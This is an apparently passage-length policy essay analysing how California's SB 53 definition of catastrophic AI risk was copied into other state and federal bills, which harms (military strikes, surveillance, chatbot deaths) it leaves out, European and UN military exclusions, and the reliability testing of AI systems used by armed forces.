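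States have ordinary reasons to copy one another. A developer that must satisfy three definitions of catastrophic risk will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on safety, and a legislature with a small staff can save months by starting from a text that has already passed elsewhere despite opposition. But because of this copying, the three states' agreement on a list does not amount to three separate judgements that it is right, and New York and Illinois have mostly missed whatever California missed.

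### How Anthropic came to cite California

Anthropic helped pass SB 53 and later cited its threshold to defend the draft federal bill. In September 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that the company saw SB 53 as a possible starting point for national rules. In June 2026, Anthropic published its own proposals, which define catastrophic risk in a way "consistent with existing US state law" and recommend, in a footnote, a definition in line with SB 53's. The draft AEGIS Act then used California's numbers.

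None of these steps is improper, and a familiar definition is easier for Congress to pass. But the precedent doesn't establish whether 50 victims is the right threshold.

The threshold fell to 50 between the July and September versions of SB 53. The committee's analyses don't credit anyone with the change, so there isn't enough evidence to say that Anthropic wrote the number itself before quoting it. Since the change made the law broader, a company looking for lighter rules would have had little reason to ask for it.

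The draft also covers fewer dangers than California's law, which Anthropic relied on for how many people must be at risk. The defence does not mention this difference. Besides the three dangers that CNA lists for the draft, California's law covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and certain crimes that a model commits unsupervised, such as murder or extortion.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt it. The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Another agency that found a model dangerous for a reason outside the list would therefore lose whatever power it might otherwise have had to stop it.

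Charlie Bullock judged the draft reasonable but weaker than the rival House bill, and he credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier companies had. That seems fair, but it means that the company most willing to accept regulation is also the one whose definitions are most likely to end up in it. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been promoting its framework to state and federal lawmakers since June, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

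### A stronger bill with nearly the same list

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats. It is tougher on the companies in several ways, but its definition of the dangers it covers closely follows California's, with the same numbers and exemptions.

The sponsors widened it in two ways. They added help with making a cyber weapon, which restores much of what SB 53 lost when it stopped counting assistance to hackers. They also replaced California's "expert-level assistance" with assistance that isn't publicly available, so a model could count even if the help it gives a would-be attacker is useful but below expert level.

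The larger difference is who sets the standards. A new under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for company frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to be assessed by a licensed outside organisation. To get a licence, the organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would judge whether a company had reduced its risks enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh them.

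Under this bill, a developer could no longer comply just by publishing modest promises and keeping them. The commerce secretary could also issue emergency orders suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50, whereas Anthropic's draft would require persuading a judge first.

In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Scott Peters, one of the Democratic sponsors, credited researchers, experts and civil-society advocates with improving the bill. Their influence may well explain the stronger oversight, but it didn't lengthen the list of harms, which suggests that the groups with access to the drafting also cared most about catastrophe.

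The House had earlier considered another draft, the Great American AI Act. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, compared this draft with the state laws and described it as focused on catastrophic risk with a few other ideas "sprinkled in". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but would leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states.

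### Governments' own fears

Politicians can know that nuclear weapons are dangerous without hearing it from an AI company. Governments were controlling weapons materials and defending power grids long before anyone trained a frontier model, and they have agencies dedicated to this work. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he mentioned that a federal institute was already preparing guidance on AI's risks to national security. Semafor reported that Senator Ted Cruz, who is working on an AI bill with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, described the bill's subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". AI companies and advocacy groups are commenting on the draft.

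Events inside the companies can still change what governments worry about. Bullock describes how Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national-security risks from AI, changed course after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities in April 2026. Lobbyists didn't have to persuade them that cyberattacks belonged on a list. But Anthropic had chosen to test for hacking and publicise what it found, and a company that doesn't test for a harm is unlikely to alarm anyone about it in this way.

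Some legislators have written lists that no frontier developer would have proposed. On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the largest models to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before release or face a fine of $1 million a day. The incidents the department would study include loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure and weapons in the hands of foreign adversaries, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

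The two senators' list of risks also includes serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. Their bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, just as SB 53 does, so they evidently thought a law could cover wider harms while regulating only frontier models. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), a hostile article in a libertarian magazine, described the bill as unlikely to pass as written. The bill shows that legislators could think of a longer list, but Congress has not passed it.

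The EU adopted a longer list. The code's additions have an obvious source outside the companies, because European legislators wrote the AI Act partly to protect fundamental rights. The three dangers the code shares with the American laws are harder to explain, since CSIS found much the same groups active in both Europe and the US.

### Scores for 21 documents

In 2026, one analyst tried to measure this pattern across a larger set of documents. The 21 documents, chosen for their prominence and geographical spread, included the EU's AI Act, international declarations and several company frameworks. The analyst scored each one from 0 to 3 on 29 kinds of risk. A document scored 0 if it ignored a risk, 1 if it mentioned the risk in passing, 2 if it had specific provisions, and 3 if those provisions were backed by audits, penalties or similar measures.

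The average score was 0.64. Alignment and control, the category that includes models escaping human direction, scored highest at 1.04, while economic risks averaged 0.30 and harms to people and society 0.35. Anthropic's framework scored 2.3 on alignment and control and 2.3 on security and conflict, compared with 1.3 and 0.5 for the EU's AI Act. But Anthropic's framework scored only 0.3 on economic risks, and Google DeepMind's scored zero.

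One person assigned these scores, and somebody else might have chosen different documents or read them more generously. The average also mixes binding laws with declarations and company policies, so the pattern partly reflects the companies' own priorities. A law on one subject will score badly on every other subject, even if neighbouring laws cover those subjects well. The scores measure coverage at one moment, so they can't show who influenced whom.

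The analyst's explanation is that rules seem to form around risks for which somebody already has a tool. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities now, but protecting people whose jobs disappear would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to work together. If this is right, legislators might end up with something like the companies' list even if they didn't admire the companies, because the companies had built most of the tools.

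### Judging each law

The evidence supports a different answer for different laws, and sometimes for different parts of the same law.

SB 1047's list of risks and the companies' frameworks had a common origin. The bill's sponsors and the developers belonged to the same circle of people worried about catastrophe, and federal officials had published similar concerns. The largest companies fought the bill, and its wording doesn't follow any one framework.

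SB 53 takes most of its listed risks from SB 1047 and its scientific case from academics, so its list, too, shares an origin with the companies' lists. Its main duty, to publish a framework and follow it, is an acknowledged copy of company practice. Critics would be right to say that companies supplied California's method of regulation, but they have much less evidence that companies supplied its list of risks.

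New York and Illinois copied their lists of risks from California, as did the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, who also strengthened the oversight. Company influence on these texts was mostly indirect, although Anthropic helped to pass both state laws. Only in the AEGIS draft did a developer choose the list, and it did so by copying a state's definition and shortening it.

The EU code probably shares part of its origin with the American laws but also reflects some independent judgement. Its core could have come from the same international discussion that shaped those laws, while its concern for fundamental rights came from European law.

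The evidence fits an account of agenda-setting in which a fairly small group of researchers, campaigners, officials and companies agreed early on what frontier AI safety was about. California wrote the American part of that agreement into law in 2025. Anyone who wanted another danger on the list had to get a hearing in Sacramento, and soldiers, foreign civilians and people outside the United States had no obvious way to get one. The evidence does not establish the stronger claim of capture, as Carpenter and Moss define it, because nobody has shown that companies intended to keep other harms off the lists and succeeded.

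## What the legal definitions leave out

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets several conditions, and a harm that fails any of them is excluded, whoever suffers it. The law can therefore leave out soldiers, foreign civilians or chatbot users without naming them. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, use almost the same definition, so its details matter beyond California.

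A large developer's published framework has to address only the dangers that fit this definition, so the company has no duty under SB 53 to look for any other harm. SB 53 leaves in place any remedies victims have under other laws.

### The parts of the definition

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to a disaster of a certain size and kind. Frontier models are by definition very large, so the law does not cover a small program that only recognises targets.

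The disaster must either cause property losses above $1 billion or involve "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, but the legislature did not define a serious injury. Property can be intangible, but a fall in a company's share value doesn't count. The loss of someone's freedom, privacy or job doesn't count either.

All of this harm must arise from "a single incident". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft that covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which could have let the state add up the victims of connected events. The final text has no rule for where one incident ends and the next begins, so a poisoning that lasts a month could count as one incident or as a separate incident each day.

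The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

- "Providing expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Under the statute, a risk must meet the size test and also fit one of these routes, although the summary in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the size test and the routes as if any one were enough. A model that could cause thousands of deaths in a way not on the list would therefore pose no catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

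The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm, another phrase the legislature left undefined. This test is probably easier to meet than the one in New York's original RAISE Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, that bill required the developer's activities to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the harm to be a probable consequence of those activities. California also exempts harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Military systems combine sensors, maps and databases from many suppliers, so after a mistaken strike a developer could blame bad data from another supplier's sensor.

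Two more exemptions cover information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, and "Lawful activity of the federal government". The federal exemption doesn't extend to foreign governments or to state and local police. But under a clause near the end of the act, a contract between a developer and a federal body takes precedence where SB 53 "strictly conflicts" with it. If a Pentagon contract barred a company from telling anyone how the military used its model, for example, the company probably wouldn't have to report an incident involving that use to California.

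### Five invented cases

The five invented cases below each involve a frontier model from a large developer. The definition concerns foreseeable risks, so the main question is whether the developer would have had to assess the danger in advance.

Suppose a criminal group makes a pathogen with a model's help and releases it at a railway station, seriously injuring 60 people. The clause on biological weapons covers this attack, but the developer could still argue that the model gave less than expert-level help, or that the group could have found the same instructions in a library. If only 40 of the injuries were serious, the attack would fall below the threshold. The developer would still have had to assess the danger, because a pathogen that injures 40 people could foreseeably have injured thousands. It is less clear whether the developer would have to report the smaller attack. Developers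 must report harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and the legislature did not specify whether that includes an attack less severe than the one they feared.

Suppose the US military bombs a building abroad because a model put it on a list of targets and an officer approved it. The strike kills 120 civilians. Their deaths count towards the threshold, since the definition applies regardless of victims' residence or nationality. But the model did not help with a weapon of mass destruction or evade anyone's control, and an officer reviewed its suggestion, so the strike fits none of the listed routes. The definition would exclude it even without the exemption for the federal government.

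The answer is less certain if the officer approved hundreds of targets a day and spent a few seconds on each, because someone could argue that such a review was not "meaningful" oversight. The model's conduct would still have to amount to murder or assault if a human had done it, and killing in a lawful military attack ordinarily isn't murder. The clause on crimes and the exemption would therefore both depend on whether the strike was lawful.

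The legislature did not say who decides whether a federal military operation was lawful. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under the act, so a state court would presumably have to rule on that, using evidence that the Pentagon holds and may have classified. The number of dead wouldn't settle the question, because the law of armed conflict permits some attacks that kill civilians. It forbids attacks aimed at civilians and attacks in which the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

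A developer also has to write its framework before the strike, when nobody can know whether the strike will be lawful. A company whose contract permits "any lawful use" will probably assume that the government will obey the law. In practice, the word "lawful" may do little to narrow the exemption.

Even so, repealing the exemption would help these civilians less than one might expect, because strikes like this one stay outside the definition as long as an officer meaningfully reviews each target. This is also true when a foreign air force uses the model. The exemption matters more for operations that a model carries out alone, such as an unsupervised federal cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage.

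In the third case, a model mistakes an American patrol for the enemy, and eight soldiers die when their own side fires on them. Eight deaths are too few to meet the legal threshold. If the same mistake sank a warship worth more than $1 billion, it would meet the property test, but it still wouldn't qualify, because a human acting on a wrong answer is not one of the listed routes.

Developers do have to report a "loss of control" that causes even one death or bodily injury. The legislature left that phrase undefined too, but a model that misleads its users is probably still under control. Developers also would not have to report a misidentification that somebody caught before it caused harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that legislators had narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm.

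An engineer who had warned that the model confused the two sides' vehicles might get little help from SB 53. Its special whistleblower protection, set out in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The section uses the same threshold of 50 victims and the same exemption for the federal government. The engineer might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force.

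A police force abroad might use a model to pick out members of an ethnic minority in camera footage and follow them around a city. The definition would exclude this even if the police were not foreign, because it counts only death, serious injury and harm to property. Surveillance of a million people would add nothing to the total. Severe psychological harm might count, since the definition refers to "serious injury" while other parts of the act specify "bodily" or "physical" injury. Even then, the surveillance would not fit any of the routes, because human officers would be directing it.

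Finally, suppose a chatbot contributes to 60 deaths over two years, each in a different household. That is enough victims, but each death looks like a separate incident, so the words "single incident" exclude them. The abandoned phrase "course of conduct" might have covered them, because a company that keeps offering a product it knows to be dangerous is arguably engaged in one. The attorney general could still argue that a single faulty update was the incident. But the chatbot's part in the deaths would also have to amount to murder or assault, and the list does not include negligence or encouraging people to harm themselves.

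The families could not seek a penalty under SB 53 themselves, though they could sue under ordinary liability law. They could also write to California's Office of Emergency Services, which takes incident reports from the public. The office must review developers' reports but "may" review those from anyone else.

Changing one condition would rarely be enough to cover these people. A threshold of five victims would still exclude the soldiers, and adding up the chatbot deaths would still exclude the families, because neither case meets the condition on how the model caused the harm.

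### Military exemptions in Europe

The EU's AI Act excludes military use much more directly. Under Article 2(3), as it appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, the Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private companies as well as armies and, unlike California's exemption, does not require the activity to be lawful.

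Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a company that sells a system for both civilian and military use must make it comply. An army can buy a civilian system and use it in war, modified or not, without the Act applying. If the army lends a military system to the police, even temporarily, the Act covers the police's use. Soldiers may therefore benefit from safeguards that a developer built for its civilian customers, but the Act doesn't require anyone to assess what happens when an army uses the system to choose targets.

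Negotiators settled the wording of the AI Act's national-security exception late, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2020 that the national-security exception in EU law covers only government activity that involves no private company. Member states responded by proposing a broader exception for a privacy law, and later put almost the same words into the AI Act. The Act's exception arguably conflicts with the 2020 ruling, so a future judgment could narrow it. Data-protection law already limits what a security agency can do with personal information that private companies collected.

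Campaign groups feared that governments would stretch the AI Act's national security exception to cover areas such as border control, since EU countries have no common definition of national security. Verfassungsblog's analysis suggests that governments may also get less from the exception than they hoped, because a developer would have to build a separate product for security agencies to avoid the Act, and that may not be profitable.

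The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 2 in July 2026 but kept the military exclusion. The same law did add a harm that American frontier laws leave out. It bans AI systems designed to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has its own treaty on AI. Its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) does not require countries to apply the treaty when they use AI to protect national security, but they must still respect international law, including human rights. Defence is excluded entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The European Commission (2025) described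 both exclusions in its summary of the treaty.

The drafters took the sentence on defence from the Council's statute, which keeps the organisation out of defence, and added that international law still applies to military AI. The exclusion for national security is harder to defend. Verfassungsblog's analysis points out that the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the Council's members, has no such general exclusion. SecurityWeek objected that in tense times a country can call almost anything a matter of national security.

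### Scientific reports without war

Scientists who advise governments on AI have left out war as well. The *International AI Safety Report* did not address autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) established a scientific panel of 40 experts to report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, with its activities "limited to the non-military domain".

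Diplomats made this limit stricter as they negotiated. A UN General Assembly draft from June 2025 mentioned the non-military domain only when describing an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The next draft limited the resolution itself to the non-military domain, and by 17 July another draft had extended the limit to everything the panel did. Countries adopted the resolution on 26 August without a vote, according to UN General Assembly records.

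A separate resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military systems from design to decommissioning but excludes civilian AI. This division works well enough for a missile's guidance software but poorly for a general-purpose model, which a hospital and an army may both use. If the model tends to invent facts, the scientific panel can report on how that affects patients but not on how it affects people under attack.

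Another report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, calls military uses "an important part of AI safety governance" but excludes them in the next sentence, citing only its "research focus". The conference is an organisation based in China. Researchers from Renmin University and the University of Cambridge led the project, and contributors came from companies including Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The report covers far more than the American short list, including false information and the effects of AI on jobs and education, and assesses how prepared 24 countries were. But even this longer list omits the harm that military AI could do to soldiers and civilians in war.

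### How far the reasons go

The chatbot and police cases fall outside SB 53 because legislators chose to regulate large, sudden disasters. Governments exempt the military for different reasons.

Many of the bodies that write AI rules have little or no authority over armed forces. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and courts would probably strike down a California law regulating how the Pentagon fights. Recital 24 of the EU AI Act describes international law as a more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

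This is a good reason to leave military decisions to national governments, but a weaker one for exempting the companies that supply them. International humanitarian law mainly governs how people fight, and it does not require a developer to publish how often its model mistakes a school for a barracks. California could have required a company in San Francisco to assess such mistakes without regulating the Pentagon. The federal government might have challenged even that as interference with its purchases, so the exemption may have spared the state a lawsuit.

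The need for secrecy is a better reason to keep information about military risks confidential than to exempt those risks from the rules. An enemy who learned which images confuse a targeting system could exploit the weakness, so developers shouldn't publish everything they find. But SB 53 lets developers redact their documents to protect national security, as long as they explain the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years. They also send California confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Legislators could have adapted either arrangement to military risks. A state emergency office may be the wrong place for military secrets, but a federal body with security clearance could receive the same information.

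Countries may also refuse to sign anything that covers their armed forces. The United States, Israel and Japan were among the observers in the Council of Europe's negotiations, according to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024). Some of them might have refused to sign a treaty that regulated defence. The UN drafts don't show which countries wanted the stricter limit, but countries seem to have accepted it to reach an agreement that nobody would oppose.

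Limiting the scientific panel to civilian AI was probably a reasonable compromise in 2025, since such a panel is better than none. The compromise becomes harder to defend the longer military AI goes without a comparable panel. The General Assembly can reconsider the existing panel's mandate during the session that opens in September 2027.

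## Military operators who depend on the systems

An officer who uses an AI system to tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones needs to know how often it gets them wrong. That error rate has to be measured on the same task, with the same sensors and in similar conditions, because a system that works well in clear daylight may do badly in smoke. The officer also needs to know when to expect mistakes and how to check an answer before anyone fires.

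A single accuracy figure can mislead badly. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass a camera, 10 of them belong to the enemy, and the system correctly classifies 99 per cent of enemy vehicles and 99 per cent of the others. It will flag nearly all of the 10 enemy vehicles, but also about 10 of the other 990. About half of its warnings will be wrong, although its maker can truthfully advertise it as 99 per cent accurate.

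Operators can manage an AI system's mistakes more easily when they can predict them. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system's performance can drop sharply in conditions that its training didn't cover, even when the change would seem irrelevant to a person. For example, a targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. An officer who knew this could switch the system off there, but one who hadn't been warned might find the failure hard to notice.

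Checking an answer takes time and people. Using a targeting system called Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps have matched a cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). This saves labour but leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

Developers' safety tests don't provide any of this, since they mostly check whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe or could escape control.

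### Measuring risk and accepting it

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies have redefined "safety" in a way that endangers soldiers as well as civilians. They start from the ideas of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on commercial nuclear power.

Starr held that engineers estimate how likely a system is to fail and how much harm would follow, while society, through its elected representatives and regulators, decides how much harm to accept in exchange for the benefits. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that a society or a person will bear, and a risk threshold is the level above which somebody has to act. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. An engineer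 could work out whether a reactor met that limit but had no special right to set it.

Starr also distinguished individual risk from societal risk. Engineers now use "individual risk" for one person's chance of dying in a year and "societal risk" for the chance of a single event that kills many people. Starr thought that autocracies and military organisations gave too much weight to societal risk, while democracies used a mixture of both.

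California's threshold of more than 50 victims in a single incident covers only societal risk, the risk of harm to many people at once. It does not cover the individual risk to soldiers from a faulty system that kills a few of them at a time.

No legislature or international body has agreed how much risk from AI is acceptable. Khlaaf and West think developers and AI safety organisations have set their own limits instead, and use the prospect of an arms race with China to justify lower standards. As a result, engineers who should only measure the risk are also deciding how many deaths to accept.

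Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint about the term "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. For a vehicle-recognition system, it would list the ways the system could cause harm, trace each failure to its causes, describe the protection against it, and show that the remaining risk falls below a threshold someone else has already set.

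AI developers use the term "safety case" more loosely than engineers do. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, uses safety cases to help set targets, whereas engineers use them to show that a system meets its targets. Developers also write "affirmative cases" to argue that a model won't undermine safety measures by itself or cause a large-scale catastrophe. These don't specify a military task or an acceptable failure rate. An official who has to approve a system for the armed forces might hear that it has a safety case and assume that it meets the older engineering standard.

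Developers could fairly reply that they wrote these documents to address dangerous capabilities, not to approve models for choosing targets. Khlaaf and West don't identify an official who confused the two. They point instead to Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that worked on how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. It tested general capabilities, much as developers do, but Khlaaf and West think it should have used established military methods. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than a generic vehicle on its general capabilities.

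### Failures in a thousand demands

Khlaaf and West use safety integrity levels as an example of a proper threshold. These levels express how dependable a protective function has to be, such as a valve that shuts when the pressure in a pipe gets too high. Each time the pressure rises that far, the valve faces a "demand", and it fails if it stays open.

| Level | Chance of failure on each demand | Expected failures in 1,000 demands | Faultless trials needed as evidence |
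|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | About 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 to 10 | About 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.1 to 1 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.01 to 0.1 | About 30,000 |

The failure rates come from Khlaaf and West, and the other figures are calculated from them. At level 2, for example, a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance of failure per demand gives one to ten expected failures in 1,000 demands. A unit that made 1,000 demands a month on a level 4 system would expect to wait between ten months and about eight years for a failure. On a level 1 system, it would expect at least ten failures a month.

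The last column shows how much testing each level requires. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. If a system passes all 300, testers can therefore be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. Each higher level requires ten times as many trials as the one before it.

### Whether the levels fit AI

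These levels apply to one function in a defined setting. A general-purpose model such as Claude or ChatGPT has no single function, so nobody could sensibly give it a level as a whole. This is consistent with Khlaaf and West's argument that nobody can judge safety in the abstract. A tester could, however, treat the model as one component and set a level for a narrower job, such as sorting vehicles in images from a particular drone.

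That would be slow and expensive. Every military use would need its own trials, and each new version of the model could make the old results unreliable. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release. Software can run through 30,000 stored images quickly, but the result holds only if those images resemble what operators will see, and an enemy will try to make sure they don't. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that current military certification procedures offer little guidance on which measurements suit AI.

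Other uses have no clear point of failure. A summary of intelligence reports can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the most important fact. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue against discussing "military AI" as one thing, because criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon's Emil Michael has described using AI to draft a report to Congress in five hours, a job that would have taken staff 200 hours. A mistake in such a report might embarrass the department, but this use of AI doesn't call for the safety standards of a nuclear plant.

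A tool that recommends targets is a harder case than an automatic shutdown system in a reactor. The shutdown system acts by itself, but a recommendation does harm only if a person follows it. Suppose the software makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations. If operators catch nine of them, one gets through, which puts the combined reliability of the software and its operators at the border between levels 2 and 3. If operators catch only half, five get through. A decision aid can therefore be held to a lower standard than a reactor control, but only if somebody has measured how many mistakes operators catch under pressure.

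Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the threshold, because AI systems fail differently from people and less predictably. This argument is persuasive for most nuclear safety equipment, since no person could do its job, but less so for a job that soldiers already do and often get wrong. If a system recognises aircraft better than an exhausted crew does, withholding it until it reaches level 4 could get people killed.

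A system's average performance can hide mistakes that no person would make, and an enemy who discovers one can exploit it repeatedly. A better test would compare operators who have the system with operators who don't, and set a separate limit on the kinds of failure that only the system produces.

### How well people catch mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants reversed their identifications when it disagreed. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen.

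Trained people may do better. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave an aircraft-recognition exercise to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. A human analyst or an AI system then offered advice, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and done the same exercise in 2022 for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

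The cadets changed their answers just over half as often as the civilians. They were also less likely to think AI is more accurate than people and more worried about its dangers, though they found it more exciting. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain this.

Some of the difference probably has a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while civilians identified 52 per cent, little better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets were also volunteers doing a survey for a small amount of course credit, in conditions very different from those in a command post under fire.

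The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and others as still going through it. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for advisers described as already tested and trained, whether human or machine. The description made little difference to the civilians.

The cadets were sensible to pay attention to testing. But the researchers had decided at random whether each piece of advice was right, so the description of the testing did not indicate how accurate the advice was. Even well-trained officers will trust a bad system if somebody wrongly tells them it has passed demanding tests.

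People can also trust a machine too little. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Telling operators to be sceptical of every recommendation would therefore cause other accidents.

Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Some of Khlaaf and West's 2025 criticisms of poor accuracy may be out of date, because today's models are far more capable. But earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more errors from over-reliance when a machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct answers in a row may stop checking and miss the first wrong one.

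### The Pentagon's own testers

The armed forces would reply that they don't need AI companies or state legislatures to look after their personnel. The Army, Navy and Air Force each test their own equipment, and a central office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Commanders have a strong reason to care about the results, because they can lose battles when equipment fails.

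This reply was stronger before May 2025, when Hegseth ordered the central office to shrink. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), referred to "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good systems. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the office went from 89 authorised civilian posts in May to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. Other starting figures are 82 civilians in post (Military Times, 2025) and 126 authorised posts (Military Times, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, 2026).

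The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in the 2024 financial year and 173 in 2025. Part of the drop came from programmes that had finished testing or that the Pentagon had cancelled or merged. But the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes than before, often in fields they didn't know well, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

The office also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, while building up new units for cyber and space. As of February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new equipment. Staff feared that the armed forces could use this route to avoid legally required tests. GAO's review covered weapons of every kind, so it can't show how much the cuts affected AI. It found no confirmed case of a hidden fault reaching troops.

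Former officials were less worried. They thought the cuts might lead to poorer second opinions without making weapons less safe, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). The individual services still run the tests. But a second opinion may be especially valuable for AI, because the first tester may have used images too similar to those in the training data.

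Outsiders now have less chance to check the weapons that military operators depend on. In 2026, the Pentagon's weapons testing office removed its annual reports from its public website, although the law requires it to publish them. People with a Defense Department access card can still read the reports. An official explained that adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from them. The concern is plausible, but Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that publication helps get dangerous faults fixed, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

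For a second review, published in October 2026, the GAO surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300 at the Pentagon. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memorandum and are not binding.

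Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division that helps projects apply those principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI remained incomplete by April. The Pentagon told GAO it was unlikely to fill the other posts while it restructured the division's parent office. It has since accepted GAO's recommendation to deal with the staffing shortage.

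The cuts complicate Khlaaf and West's account of who lowers safety standards. Hegseth, who reduced independent testing, is a government official, not a developer. On fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic, a developer, wanted the stricter standard. Starr's principle still applies, since a decision by a defence secretary acting alone is not the broad democratic deliberation Starr had in mind.

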